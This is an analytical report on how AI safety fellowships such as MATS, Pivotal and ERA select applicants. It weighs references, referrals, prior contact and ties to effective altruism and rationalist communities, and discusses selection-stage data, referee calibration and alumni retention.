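# Referrals and community ties in admissions to AI safety programs

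## How personal ties enter admissions to AI safety programs

AI safety fellowships are funded research placements for people who want to work on reducing the risks of advanced AI. A fellow usually spends two to five months on one project with an established researcher as mentor, and many fellows then take jobs in the field. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a nonprofit program in Berkeley and London, is among the best known. For its winter 2027 cohort, it offers twelve weeks with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere, a stipend of $6,400 a month, a computing budget, housing and meals. MATS reports that it has 631 alumni and that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security.

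AI safety programs admit few applicants. MATS says in its advice to applicants that it admits about 4–7%. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London with about 25 places, typically admits around 3% and says similar programs admit 1–5%. Cambridge's ERA fellowship plans to take 30 to 35 people for ten weeks in early 2027, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The AI company Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work there full-time on safety. Selection can also be slow. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, a placement in AI policy research, put candidates through an automated assessment, a paid work test and an interview, with final decisions in March.

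Organizers have far more applicants than places, and must choose using forms, tests and short conversations. Some applicants also have a known researcher who will vouch for them, a mentor who has already seen their work, or friends in the circles where the field began. Programs differ in how much of this information they ask for, and people in the field disagree about how much of it programs should use.

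### Effective altruism and the rationalist community

Those circles are mainly the effective altruism movement and the rationalist community. Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways of doing good and act on them. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a forum that the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its members care about reasoning well and, from early on, about risks from AI. Both groups took the danger seriously when few universities or companies did. Rationalist writers supplied many of the early arguments, and effective altruists much of the early money and many of the recruits.

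AI safety programs still have visible ties to effective altruism. MATS recommends LessWrong to applicants as a place to share ideas and get feedback, and refers job-seekers to the EA Opportunities Board and 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that came out of effective altruism. MATS also lists Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker with roots in the same movement (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), as a possible funder. Coefficient Giving employs 13 of the 34 strategy and governance mentors listed on the page for Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, a five-month program at a research center in Berkeley. These ties don't make membership in the movement a condition of entry, and both MATS and Constellation tell applicants that they need no earlier experience in AI safety.

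### Four kinds of tie

People often speak of "connections" as one thing, but a program learns something different from each kind.

A *reference* is an assessment of an applicant by a referee, someone the applicant names. MATS sends referees a form with its own set of questions instead of asking for a letter, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. The form should make answers about different applicants easier to compare.

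A *referral* is a third party's suggestion to a program that a particular person should apply or be admitted. It may carry much less information than a reference. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other sciences into AI alignment, once offered a bounty for referrals. Roughly, a referral counted if the referrer was the first to tell the applicant about the fellowship, or if their encouragement was the main reason the applicant applied. Someone could meet that test without having any view of the applicant's ability. This kind of referral only brings a person into the applicant pool. A private message to a mentor ("you should take her") is also a referral, but it works much more like a reference.

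*Prior contact* covers any dealings between an applicant and the organizers or mentors before the application, such as a course, an event, joint work or an earlier application. Programs sometimes create it on purpose. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) announced that one stream (a mentor or group of mentors who choose their own fellows) would take about 32 candidates through five weeks of online training and then invite about 8 to the in-person program. By the final choice, those 8 would have a tie to the stream, but they would have gained it by applying, and it would be based on five weeks of work.

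*Community membership* means belonging to effective altruism or the rationalist community. For example, an applicant may have posted research notes on LessWrong for a year and know some of the people who comment there. Membership can matter even if programs don't ask about it on their forms, because it tends to produce the other ties. MATS advises applicants to publish their findings partly to "cultivate strong references". Membership is also the hardest tie to study, because no public data appear to break down any program's admissions by membership in either community.

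### The stages of MATS's summer 2026 selection

The most detailed account of how one program selects applicants is an unsigned analysis of MATS application records, generated on 10 May 2026 and posted on a public website. Nobody has confirmed it as a MATS publication, so its numbers need some caution, but they are consistent with what MATS has published. In the analysis, 5.7% of applicants received an offer, which is within the range MATS reports. MATS told applicants for the same cohort to expect a general application followed by reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on the stream.

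The summer 2026 cohort was the first with a centralized review. Before that, each stream reviewed its own applicants. The new process had three stages, and the unsigned analysis gives the number of applicants at each in its chapter *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Point in the process | Applicants | Share of all who applied |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the language-model screen (Stage 1) | 1,991 | 90.4% |
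| Reached review by streams (Stage 3) | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

In Stage 1, applicants described their background and motivation and picked research tracks. A language model screened out the roughly one in ten applicants who clearly fell below a minimum bar. According to the chapter on stream recommendations in the same unsigned analysis, the model also gave each applicant an advisory recommendation for every stream, on a four-point scale from "strong advance" to "strong reject", and the streams saw these recommendations later.

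Stage 2 cut much deeper. A language model scored applicants' materials against rubrics, and in the empirical track (machine learning research, by far the largest) the scores went into a composite:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score was 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. A relevance multiplier scaled the research score by 1.0 for experience that directly matched the applicant's chosen streams, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. Research skills therefore had an effective weight of 0.30 instead of 0.50 for someone from a distant field. Roughly the top 600 applicants by composite score advanced, but 804 reached Stage 3, and side routes account for at least part of the difference.

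In Stage 3, applicants chose particular streams, and each stream reviewed its applicants and wrote a ranked list. About 519 people reached a work test or similar engagement with a stream. Streams ranked 189 of them, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on a waitlist.

Personal ties could first make a difference before Stage 1, when people find out that the program exists. MATS announced its winter 2027 round on LessWrong and asked readers to share the post with people they knew who would be a strong fit. This is an efficient way to reach people already connected to the community. MATS has also advertised more widely, on an academic mailing list for language-data researchers, and the notice of the five-week training went out on a list for theoretical computer scientists. The number of applicants from each source isn't public.

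Each applicant could name up to two referees. In the unsigned analysis's chapter *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, an AI labeler sorted the referees into eight types, and 1,791 applicants had at least one referee with a label. Only 250 of them, about one in seven, had a referee at an AI safety organization, while 772 had an academic in AI or machine learning. A good student at a university with no safety researchers can get a strong academic reference without much trouble, but can't get one from a safety researcher at short notice.

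The type of referee did not directly affect the Stage 1 or Stage 2 scores. Field experience could still help at those stages in other ways, including through the relevance multiplier, which openly rewarded it. According to the unsigned analysis's chapter on AI safety engagement, the form also asked about earlier AI safety courses, programs and organizations. It had applicants rank AI risks, and each ranking was scored from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. Regular readers of LessWrong have probably seen the reasoning behind such an ordering, which a newcomer would have to work out. The ranking score isn't one of the three parts of the composite, though, and the analysis doesn't specify exactly how it entered the early decisions.

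At Stage 3, the reviewers in each stream could read the references. About three quarters of the remaining applicants were eliminated at this stage, so reviewers saw the references when human judgment had the most influence on who advanced. Streams ranked applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization more often than applicants without one, but that alone can't separate the effect of the reference from the applicant's strength.

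Finally, a mentor may already know the applicant. The clearest case in the records is a group of 23 applicants whom one mentor had previously trained, described in the unsigned analysis's chapter on special routes into Stage 3. Streams ranked 5 of the 9 who passed Stage 2 in the ordinary way and 8 of the 14 who failed it, so the composite score made no visible difference to this group's chances. Streams ranked none of the 892 other empirical applicants who failed Stage 2 and had no special route, but that is nearly true by definition, since those applicants never reached the streams.

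The group is small, and the unsigned analysis doesn't establish whether this was favoritism. The mentor had seen these people work and may have known something that a rubric applied to a written application could not capture. Or the mentor may have overrated people they already knew.

Having applied before is a much more common form of prior contact. According to the unsigned analysis's chapter on returning applicants, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had done so, and streams ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. This gap could also have innocent explanations, since people who came close the first time are more likely to try again, and a second application is often better than the first. MATS tells rejected applicants that an earlier attempt doesn't count against them and encourages them to reapply.

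MATS has since changed some details. For winter 2027, applicants give contact details for two referees in Stage 1, and MATS contacts referees only for selected candidates in Stage 2. Mentors then rank applicants, and a matching process combines their rankings with the applicants' own.

### What other programs ask for

Other programs' published rules vary a good deal, even between programs that recruit from much the same pool.

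| Program and round | References | When it contacts referees | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | Two referees | Stage 2, select candidates only | Asks readers to share the call; mentions no payment |
| Anthropic Fellows, May and July 2026 | Yes | First step, with the initial application | None mentioned |
| ERA, winter 2027 | Yes | Alongside second-round interviews | None mentioned |
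| Pivotal, third quarter of 2026 | None in the listed stages | Not stated | $1,000 if Pivotal accepts the person |
| GovAI, summer 2026 | None in the assessment, work test or interview rounds | Not stated | None mentioned for this round |
| Astra, January 2026 | None mentioned | Not stated | None mentioned |

The timing of a reference check affects how much it matters. For its May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic put the check in the same step as the initial application, before any technical test. With an early check, applicants need a willing referee to apply at all, and a warm or lukewarm reference can influence every later stage. ERA waits until an applicant has passed a first interview, so a missing or weak reference can hurt only people who have already shown some ability on their own. Anthropic may also be moving toward later checks. In a later posting for its Economics & Policy workstream,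 which a job board reproduced, Anthropic says only that it "may ask for references later in the process". But that is a different workstream, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, a guide to an autumn cohort, still describes applicants submitting professional references at the start.

Paying for referrals is fairly common, and at least one program has raised the amount. Pivotal offered $100 per accepted candidate in 2025 and $1,000 a year later. CAIRF's *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* offered a $200 referral payment for its January 2026 start. In 2024, Impact Academy, which places fellows with safety organizations, promised $2,000 for each person referred through its form and selected for placement. PIBBSS offered $500 for an accepted applicant and $100 for one who reached an interview.

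These bounties look like spending on outreach, since an organization that already heard from everyone it wanted would have little reason to pay for referrals. A paid referral also doesn't necessarily make admission easier. CAIRF, for example, puts referred candidates through its regular application process. But Pivotal, Impact Academy and PIBBSS all advertised their rewards on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and people tend to refer people they know. A bounty posted there may well find new applicants, but probably ones who know someone in the existing community.

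On its page of current opportunities, GovAI describes a staff job whose projects might include "running and expanding our referral pipeline". It is unclear from the page whether a referral changes how GovAI treats an application or only prompts someone to apply.

The Astra page mentions neither references nor referrals. This is a little surprising because Constellation, which runs Astra, also manages applications for the Anthropic Fellows Program, including the reference check. Astra may not use references, or the request for them may appear only in the application form.

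## The case that a trusted reference tells a program what the application cannot

Programs that check references hope to learn what forms and tests leave out. A fellow has to pick a question worth answering, notice when an approach has stopped working, and keep going for weeks without detailed instructions. Researchers call this judgment *research taste*. Someone who has worked with an applicant for months has watched them exercise it, while a reviewer has only the applicant's own account and perhaps the results of a few hours of testing.

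### What is hard to see in an application

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies the inner workings of AI models, and has mentored about 50 junior researchers. In the 2025 call for applicants to his MATS stream, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he writes that research taste takes a long time to gain because the feedback is poor. He adds in *My research process* (2025) that this problem is worst for large strategic decisions, such as which project to take on. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah writes that properly testing an idea often takes several months of work, and he suggests asking a mentor to rate ideas as a quicker substitute. A reference check similarly lets a program draw on the judgment of someone who knows the applicant instead of spending months testing the applicant itself.

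Independence is also hard to judge from outside. BlueDot, which runs introductory AI safety courses, talked to hiring managers at more than ten organizations for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers' main difficulty was finding people who could own and lead work by themselves and who cared deeply about AI risk. A published paper shows that a project succeeded, but it doesn't show whether the applicant or the supervisor had the idea and rescued the project when it went wrong, which a co-author usually knows.

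There is some evidence that applications are a weak guide to how fellows perform. The unsigned and unconfirmed analysis of MATS records compared application data with mentors' later ratings of fellows in its chapter *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* The data included coding-test scores, education and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for things like research independence and publications. In three successive cohorts, these features accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. (The chapter's text puts the share below 25% every time, which contradicts its own figures for two of the cohorts.)

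Each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data, and a statistical model fitted to so few people tends to look better than it is. But everyone in the comparison had already been selected, probably in part on these same features, which makes the features look less useful than they would be in the full applicant pool. The analysis also attributes much of a fellow's performance to the project and the match with the mentor, which a referee couldn't foresee either. So even if the application predicts little, it doesn't follow that a referee would predict more. In the one cohort that allowed a comparison, the unsigned analysis found only slightly higher ratings for fellows with a referee at an AI safety organization.

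A program can also try to test research taste directly. For summer 2026, many MATS streams used an exercise in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. According to the unsigned analysis's chapter *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, scores on this exercise had an AUC of 0.634 for predicting which of 393 test-takers at least one stream would rank. AUC is the chance that a measure places a randomly chosen selected applicant above a randomly chosen unselected one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The composite score did about as well on the same people, at 0.624. Streams ranked 47% of applicants in the test's top tier and 12% of those in its bottom tier, so the test had some value. But the AUC measures how well the test predicts the streams' own choices, so a modest AUC could mean that the test or the streams missed something.

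Misuse of AI tools is a newer problem for the same test. Twenty-four applicants got the label "Cheated" for it, and they averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4. Streams ranked only three of them. Someone noticed the misuse in these cases, but a program can't count on noticing it every time.

Research on freelance work suggests that language models have already made written applications less useful. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price. Before language models were common, employers would pay more for workers who tailored their proposals to the job. A one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring helped a worker as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job.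 After language models spread, employers' preference for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted completion. In a simulated market where proposals carry no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than in the market before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Employers seem to have responded by relying less on tailoring and more on workers' reputations. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same site to study the launch of a tool that writes proposals for workers. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 52%, while the correlation between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply rose by 22%. By analogy, a fellowship that has stopped trusting its essay questions might reasonably give more weight to what people who know the applicant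 say.

Galdin and Silbert also estimate that the characteristics employers could observe directly, including reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. Employers may have turned to reputation because it was hard to fake, even though it was a poor guide to ability. A colleague's detailed assessment should reveal more about ability than a reputation score from short jobs, but a program would still have to check.

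### What employers told MATS

The best evidence that people in the field value references comes from MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a summary of 23 interviews that John Teichman of MATS conducted with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the fourth quarter of 2025. MATS chose the organizations based on its own understanding of the field, and they included funders, think tanks, AI companies, safety organizations and government bodies. Most of the interviews dealt with technical work, so the findings on governance have less evidence behind them. MATS calls the result "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study" and doesn't report how many interviewees mentioned references.

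The summary attributes the demand for references to a shortage of supervisors. Even an organization with money can't grow quickly if it has few senior researchers, because each can supervise only a limited number of juniors well. Organizations therefore look for people who need little help, and they can tolerate few mistakes. Under these conditions, MATS concludes, direct experience of working with someone, together with a calibrated reference, becomes "the dominant hiring signal". In its account, a hiring manager learns much more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

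This applies only to some references. The interviewees saw little value in ordinary academic letters, and one complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". But evaluations from known AI safety researchers carried a lot of weight, and some organizations wanted fellows to leave their programs with a standard evaluation from their mentor.

The interviewees also thought that a three-month fellowship project was often too short for even a mentor to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. This supports the case for references, since an application form must reveal even less than three months of work. But many of the references that count in this field come from such projects, so they will have the same limitation. Other organizations wanted shorter trials of about four weeks, which would let them look at four to five times as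 many candidates and find out who could work well in their own setting.

MATS also has a stake in the conclusion. If employers want people whom a known researcher has watched at work, they have a good reason to hire MATS fellows, and funders have one to pay for the program. The summary ends by inviting donations. The finding may still be right, but MATS chose the interviewees, asked the questions and condensed the answers.

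A second survey from the same year gives the idea much less support. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Benjamin Todd and a colleague asked 38 people running leading AI safety organizations about their hiring needs. The published summary doesn't mention references, though it does advise people to attend events and get to know others in the field, especially in Washington. Respondents strongly emphasized doing work in public, such as writing posts and sharing projects, because employers need to know that a person can do the work. The summary is a newsletter for job-seekers, who can publish a project sooner than they can get a respected colleague to vouch for them, and this may be why it leaves references out. Still, the respondents evidently valued public work, which lets people show their ability without knowing anyone in the field.

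### From hiring to admissions

Both surveys are about jobs. A fellowship is a different decision, and part of the argument gets weaker along the way.

An organization may spend many months supervising a bad hire and face a difficult dismissal, whereas a fellowship ends after a few months whatever happens. Fellowships also exist partly to produce the evidence that employers want. MATS says they are an important hiring pipeline because they offer a long period of observation. A program that admitted only people with a trusted reference would observe only people whom someone had already observed. Fellowship applicants are also earlier in their careers, and few MATS applicants can name a referee at an AI safety organization.

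The claim about scarce supervision partly applies here. Nanda's stream takes about eight fellows, who work in pairs, and he meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. He therefore spends six hours a week on these meetings for twelve weeks, while also running a research team. If one pair can't do the work, 18 of those hours are largely wasted, and two other applicants have missed out on a place.

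But places can run out before mentors' time does. For its winter 2024–25 program, MATS expected to have about 80 places, and the 87 people who applied to be mentors asked for 223 fellows between them, nearly three times as many. The mentors MATS most wanted may still have been short of time, and admitting the wrong person wastes a funded place in any case. Even so, the constraint on unknown applicants in that round was the number of places, not the total supply of willing supervisors.

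MATS lists "credible references" as one of the marks of its strongest candidates, along with mission alignment (the degree to which an applicant shares the program's aim) and a relevant track record. It does not call references the dominant signal, which is consistent with a process that includes tests and work samples.

Nanda's own selection process gets the information another way, by having applicants do research. They spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice and write up what they learned. They may use language models freely, because he wants to know how well they would do with the tools researchers use. The best applicants go through a paid online trial like the five-week one described earlier, and places depend largely on a two-week research sprint in pairs at the end. Nanda calls the first step very noisy, but five of the eight fellows in one earlier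 cohort had little experience in his area, and he reports that they were doing very well.

This supports the premise that working with an applicant reveals more than a form does. It also shows that a mentor can see an applicant's work firsthand instead of relying on someone else's opinion. But the program has to pay about four times as many people for the trial as it will admit, and every applicant gives up at least a day and a half of work. A mentor who can call a trusted colleague gets some of the same information in ten minutes. The strongest practical case for references is that they let a program use what someone else has already observed.

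### Why it matters who gives the praise

The interviewees' distinction between a known researcher and an enthusiastic professor is one of calibration. A program can interpret a calibrated referee's ratings because it knows whom else the referee has rated and how those people turned out.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 1,000 people apply and one in ten is strong. A calibrated referee gives the top rating to 60% of strong applicants and 5% of the others. A generous referee gives it to 95% of strong applicants and 80% of the others. If each referee rated all 1,000 people, the results would be:

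| | Calibrated referee | Generous referee |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants with a top rating (out of 100) | 60 | 95 |
| Other applicants with a top rating (out of 900) | 45 | 720 |
| Chance that a top-rated applicant is strong | 57% | 12% |
| Chance that an applicant without a top rating is strong | 4% | 3% |

Of the applicants the calibrated referee praises, 60 / (60 + 45), or about 57%, are strong. For the generous referee, the share is 95 / (95 + 720), or about 12%, which is hardly better than the 10% the program started with. The generous referee recognizes more of the strong applicants, but the calibrated referee's praise is more useful because other applicants rarely get it. A strong applicant is 12 times as likely as another applicant to be praised by the calibrated referee, and only 1.2 times as likely to be praised by the generous one.

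Suppose a program receives a top rating from a professor it has never heard of, and thinks the professor is equally likely to be as careful as the first referee or as generous as the second. The chance that the applicant is strong is then about 17%. If the professor is in fact as careful as the first referee, the true figure is 57%, but the program can't know that. An applicant can lose most of the benefit of an excellent reference because the reader doesn't know the person who wrote it.

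Few programs can be as sure of a referee's habits as the example assumes. Suppose a program has seen a referee rate 20 people who turned out not to be strong. On average, a referee who gives undeserved top ratings 5% of the time would give one, and a referee who does so 15% of the time would give three. But the second referee would give one or none in about 18% of such samples by chance. Twenty is also a lot of ratings from one person, and a program finds out only about the people it admits. MATS doesn't define "calibrated" in its summary, and the interviewees may have meant something looser, such as a colleague whose standards they know from working together. Knowing a colleague's standards is still useful, but nobody has measured how useful.

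### Why a referee might be honest

Knowing a referee's standards helps only if the referee sticks to them. Referees often have something to gain from an applicant's success, because a mentor whose former students get good places looks like a good mentor. The usual reply is that referees who expect to be asked again have a reputation to protect, since overselling a weak applicant this year makes it harder to place a strong one next year. This applies to AI safety researchers who often refer people to the same few programs, and to economics professors who write to the same doctoral programs every year, but much less to a professor who writes to MATS once.

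*Reputation, Competition, and Lies in Labor Market Recommendations* (Câmara, Jia and Raffiee, 2022) turns this reasoning into a formal model. In the model, an adviser knows whether a candidate is good, but the employer doesn't. The adviser gets a private benefit if the employer hires the candidate, and the employer can't see how large it is. The adviser's reputation rises if a recommended hire turns out well and falls if the hire turns out badly. By assumption, an adviser with a better reputation loses more by lying.

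The adviser always recommends a good candidate, since that brings both the private benefit and a better reputation. With a weak candidate, the adviser weighs the private benefit against the damage to reputation and lies if the benefit is large enough. Advisers with high reputations have more to lose, so they lie less often. Their reputations tend to rise further as a result, while those of advisers with low reputations, who lie more, tend to fall further. Employers who know an adviser's reputation can discount the recommendation accordingly.

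Advisers in the model also lie less to employers who have better alternatives, because a false recommendation is then less likely to get a weak candidate hired and isn't worth the risk. This might apply to a fellowship that rejects more than 90% of its applicants.

Referrals are more useful to employers in other models. In *Employee referrals as a screening device*, Ekinci (2016) considers employees whose own standing depends on the people they refer. These employees have a reason to refer able candidates even if their referral bonus does not depend on the new hire's performance. Câmara and colleagues describe a model by Saloner (1985) in which competition between two advisers leads them to reveal enough for the employer to choose as well as if it knew everything they know.

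These results are all theoretical and depend on their assumptions. For reputation to keep a referee honest, a program has to learn how its fellows did and remember who recommended them. MATS could do this because it has mentors' ratings of its fellows and a record of their referees. A stream with one mentor and two new fellows a year will have to rely on memory. Reputation also does nothing about honest mistakes. A mentor may sincerely overrate everyone they have trained, and a test of sincerity would not catch the error.

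### Favoritism and untested habits

Many people worry first that referees will favor their friends. Concern for reputation only partly prevents this, since even a highly regarded adviser in Câmara and colleagues' model will recommend a weak candidate if the personal benefit is large enough. The damage depends on how often this happens. In the invented example, suppose that friendship raises the calibrated referee's rate of undeserved top ratings from 5% to 15%. An applicant with a top rating then has a 31% chance of being strong. That is much lower than the earlier 57%, but still three times the starting figure and much higher than the generous professor's 12%.

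A reference shaped by some favoritism still has value, but it is harder to interpret. A program can correct for a referee who is always generous, but not easily for one who is generous only to certain people. Asking how the referee knows the applicant would help a little. The applicants whom one MATS mentor had previously trained are a real example of this problem.

A more serious objection is that the MATS interviewees described what they rely on when they hire but didn't show that it works. MATS didn't compare their judgments with how the people they hired later performed. When a reader of the summary asked whether anyone had checked the predictions in its 2024 predecessor, the reply was that MATS hadn't expressly done so.

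People who have to live with their hiring mistakes deserve some trust. If strong endorsements from colleagues had often led to bad hires, managers would probably have noticed and stopped relying on them. But managers rarely learn what became of the people they turned down, so they could reject many able strangers for years without seeing any reason to change their method. The interviews are therefore better evidence that trusted references help organizations avoid bad hires than that people without such references would have done worse.

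## The case for admitting people who already share the field's aims

References are mostly evidence of whether someone can do research. They are weaker evidence of what that person will do with the training, and a very able fellow might take an ordinary machine learning job a month after the program ends. Some people therefore want programs to select for mission alignment in its own right. They argue that committed people are more likely to stay in safety work, that training uncommitted people may speed up AI development, and that people who already know the field need less teaching.

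On its advice page, MATS asks for "clear mission alignment" and for people who want more than "a general career in AI". Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, defended this preference in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023). Critics had complained that training programs were growing the field too fast, sending people into ordinary AI development and bringing in naive or overly deferential newcomers. Kidd called these real concerns and answered in part that MATS tries to attract and select people who want to reduce catastrophic risk.

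### Do committed people stay?

Safety work can pay less than the alternatives, so a program has reason to ask whether its fellows will accept lower pay. In 2023, MATS used its own pay as a partial test. Its grants were well below what its median fellow could earn in an industry internship, and Kidd listed this among the barriers that made MATS less attractive than comparable industry programs. Accepting a pay cut is more convincing than an enthusiastic essay, although it is easier for people with savings.

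Most MATS alumni seem to stay in the field. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The share among all alumni of those programs would be about 36% if no nonrespondents were doing such work, and about 90% if all of them were. MATS's newer figure, for everyone who finished before 2026, is 75%, so the survey probably wasn't far off.

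"Independent research" can mean anything from a well-funded project to a gap between jobs. MATS used stricter categories in its follow-up of fellows who continued into its spring 2024 extension, all of whom it had already selected twice. About five months later, MATS found 61% working full-time on AI safety and 22% doing some safety-related work.

A survey from late 2025 deserves little weight, though it shows even higher retention. It appears in the chapter *Where do MATS alumni go?* of the unsigned, unconfirmed analysis of MATS records. The table shows that between 83% and 100% of respondents from each cohort worked at an AI safety organization, but the summary below it gives "50–80%+". For the most recent cohort, the table lists 94% at a safety organization and 100% at a leading AI company, so the categories must overlap or contain errors. Successful alumni were also more likely to respond,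 according to the analysis.

None of these surveys compares more and less committed fellows, which is what the argument needs. MATS may have had few uncommitted fellows to compare, and a program that admits almost nobody with low motivation can't learn how often such people leave. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reports that mentors rated fellows' motivation at an average of 8.9 out of 10 after the program. A 10 meant that improving AI outcomes was by far the fellow's main motivation, and a 5 meant that the fellow might switch focus if the work became too inconvenient. Mentors' average ratings for technical skill and research taste were about 7.

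A program with high retention may still make little difference, because some fellows would have entered the field anyway. In an invented example, 90% of committed fellows end up in safety work, but 60% would have done so without the program. Among less committed fellows, 60% end up there, and 10% would have otherwise. The program then adds 30 safety researchers for every 100 committed fellows and 50 for every 100 others. The problem is real, since half of the summer 2023 fellows told MATS that they might have spent the summer on independent research without the program.

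Commitment can also come from the training. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their choice of path. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a member of Coefficient Giving's staff cites its survey work as evidence that such projects have large and predictable effects. Coefficient Giving funds many of these projects, and a survey of people in the field misses those who took a course and lost interest. Still, if many current researchers chose their career partly because of a program, strict screening for prior commitment would have turned some of them away.

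### Could training the wrong people speed up AI?

People in the field call work that makes AI systems more powerful *capabilities* research. The worry is that fellows will use the skills, contacts and résumé line they gain from a fellowship to get capabilities jobs. Kidd replied that most MATS fellows would have worked in AI anyway, since the median fellow was already a graduate student in machine learning or a related subject.

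Kidd also thought that one more median MATS fellow working on safety is worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers work on things that matter little and safety has more easy progress left to make. A program would then do net harm only if more than five-sixths of its fellows went into capabilities work, using the lower ratio, or more than ten-elevenths, using the higher one. If he is right, the danger of speeding up AI is a weak reason to screen for commitment.

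But his estimate is about median researchers. Rocket and colleagues expect most of MATS's impact to come from a few exceptional people, and the harm could be just as concentrated. One former fellow who finds a much better way to train models could outweigh dozens of median ones. On this view, a program should worry most about its most capable uncommitted applicants, who also have the best test scores.

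Few MATS alumni report having gone into capabilities work. In the 2024 survey, one person did, or 1.4%. MATS first published 7%, then corrected it because two of the people counted had finished the program too late to be included and two others had replied after data collection closed. Including the two late replies would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that misleading because other alumni also replied late. The true figure could be higher, since people who have left safety may be less willing to answer a survey from MATS.

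It also depends on what counts as capabilities work. Alumni on safety teams at AI companies generally classed their work as alignment, and some chose both alignment and capabilities. A remark posted with the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) describes most AI safety fellowships as "internship programmes for the labs", which its writer thought was fine. Research that makes a model easier to control may also make it easier to sell. Screening applicants' motives can't prevent this, because well-motivated fellows can do the same research.

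### Who needs less teaching?

In 2023, mentors often had only one or two hours a week to discuss technical work with each fellow, or 8 to 16 hours over the eight-week main program. A mentor who spent three of those hours explaining why anyone expects advanced AI to be dangerous would have 19% to 38% less time for technical work. MATS required background knowledge equivalent to AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Kidd described this requirement only as another barrier to entry, but it could also save mentors' time. MATS still tells applicants that they should know the main models of AI risk.

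Someone can learn this much from a course without joining a community. MATS taught some of it too. Before the summer 2023 program, it ran a month of online training that included discussion groups for a second course, Alignment 201. About a quarter of the fellows attended none of the four sessions, and only about 15% attended all of them. Many mentors had assigned their own reading, and some told fellows to give the course a low priority. These mentors seem to have cared more about preparation in their own specialty, which years on LessWrong might not provide.

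A broader version of the argument concerns the field's standards. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, an influential 2022 memo opposed building a mass movement because it would dilute the field's quality. The article argues in response that AI companies have since grown two- or threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution. That isn't a very good answer, because a company can assign people to projects and dismiss those who do badly, and a research field can't. But prior familiarity with the field may not improve standards if newcomers have all absorbed the same views from the same few writers.

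### What happened when MATS advertised more widely

MATS had mostly recruited by word of mouth, in AI safety Slack groups, on job boards such as 80,000 Hours', and on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. For summer 2023, it added a post on Twitter and a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. It also advertised more to AI safety student groups. In the discussion under Kidd's post, MATS said it expected the average quality of applicants to fall somewhat but hadn't yet seen a massive influx from the new sources.

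MATS accepted 69 of 461 applicants, about 15%. Individual mentors accepted between 0% and 31% of their applicants, and one found nobody who met the standard. Afterwards, Rocket and colleagues wrote that MATS should screen applicants more strictly. They thought that some fellows were unlikely to do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and that better application questions could have identified those fellows.

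Without results by channel, we can't tell whether people who came through YouTube did any worse, so we can't say that the advertising was to blame. The main change MATS described was hiring a company to test applicants' software engineering, which suggests that the problem was not mainly a lack of commitment.

Average quality may be the wrong thing to watch. If wider advertising brings in 200 weak applicants and ten excellent ones, the average falls but the program can admit a better cohort, as long as reviewers can tell them apart. A larger pool does take more time to review, and in 2023 much of that time came from mentors, who had the least to spare. By summer 2026, the number of completed applications had nearly doubled from 1,184 four rounds earlier, according to the unsigned analysis's chapter *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* But by then a language model did the first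 screen, so advertising widely took much less of mentors' time.

### Scoring an applicant's ranking of risks

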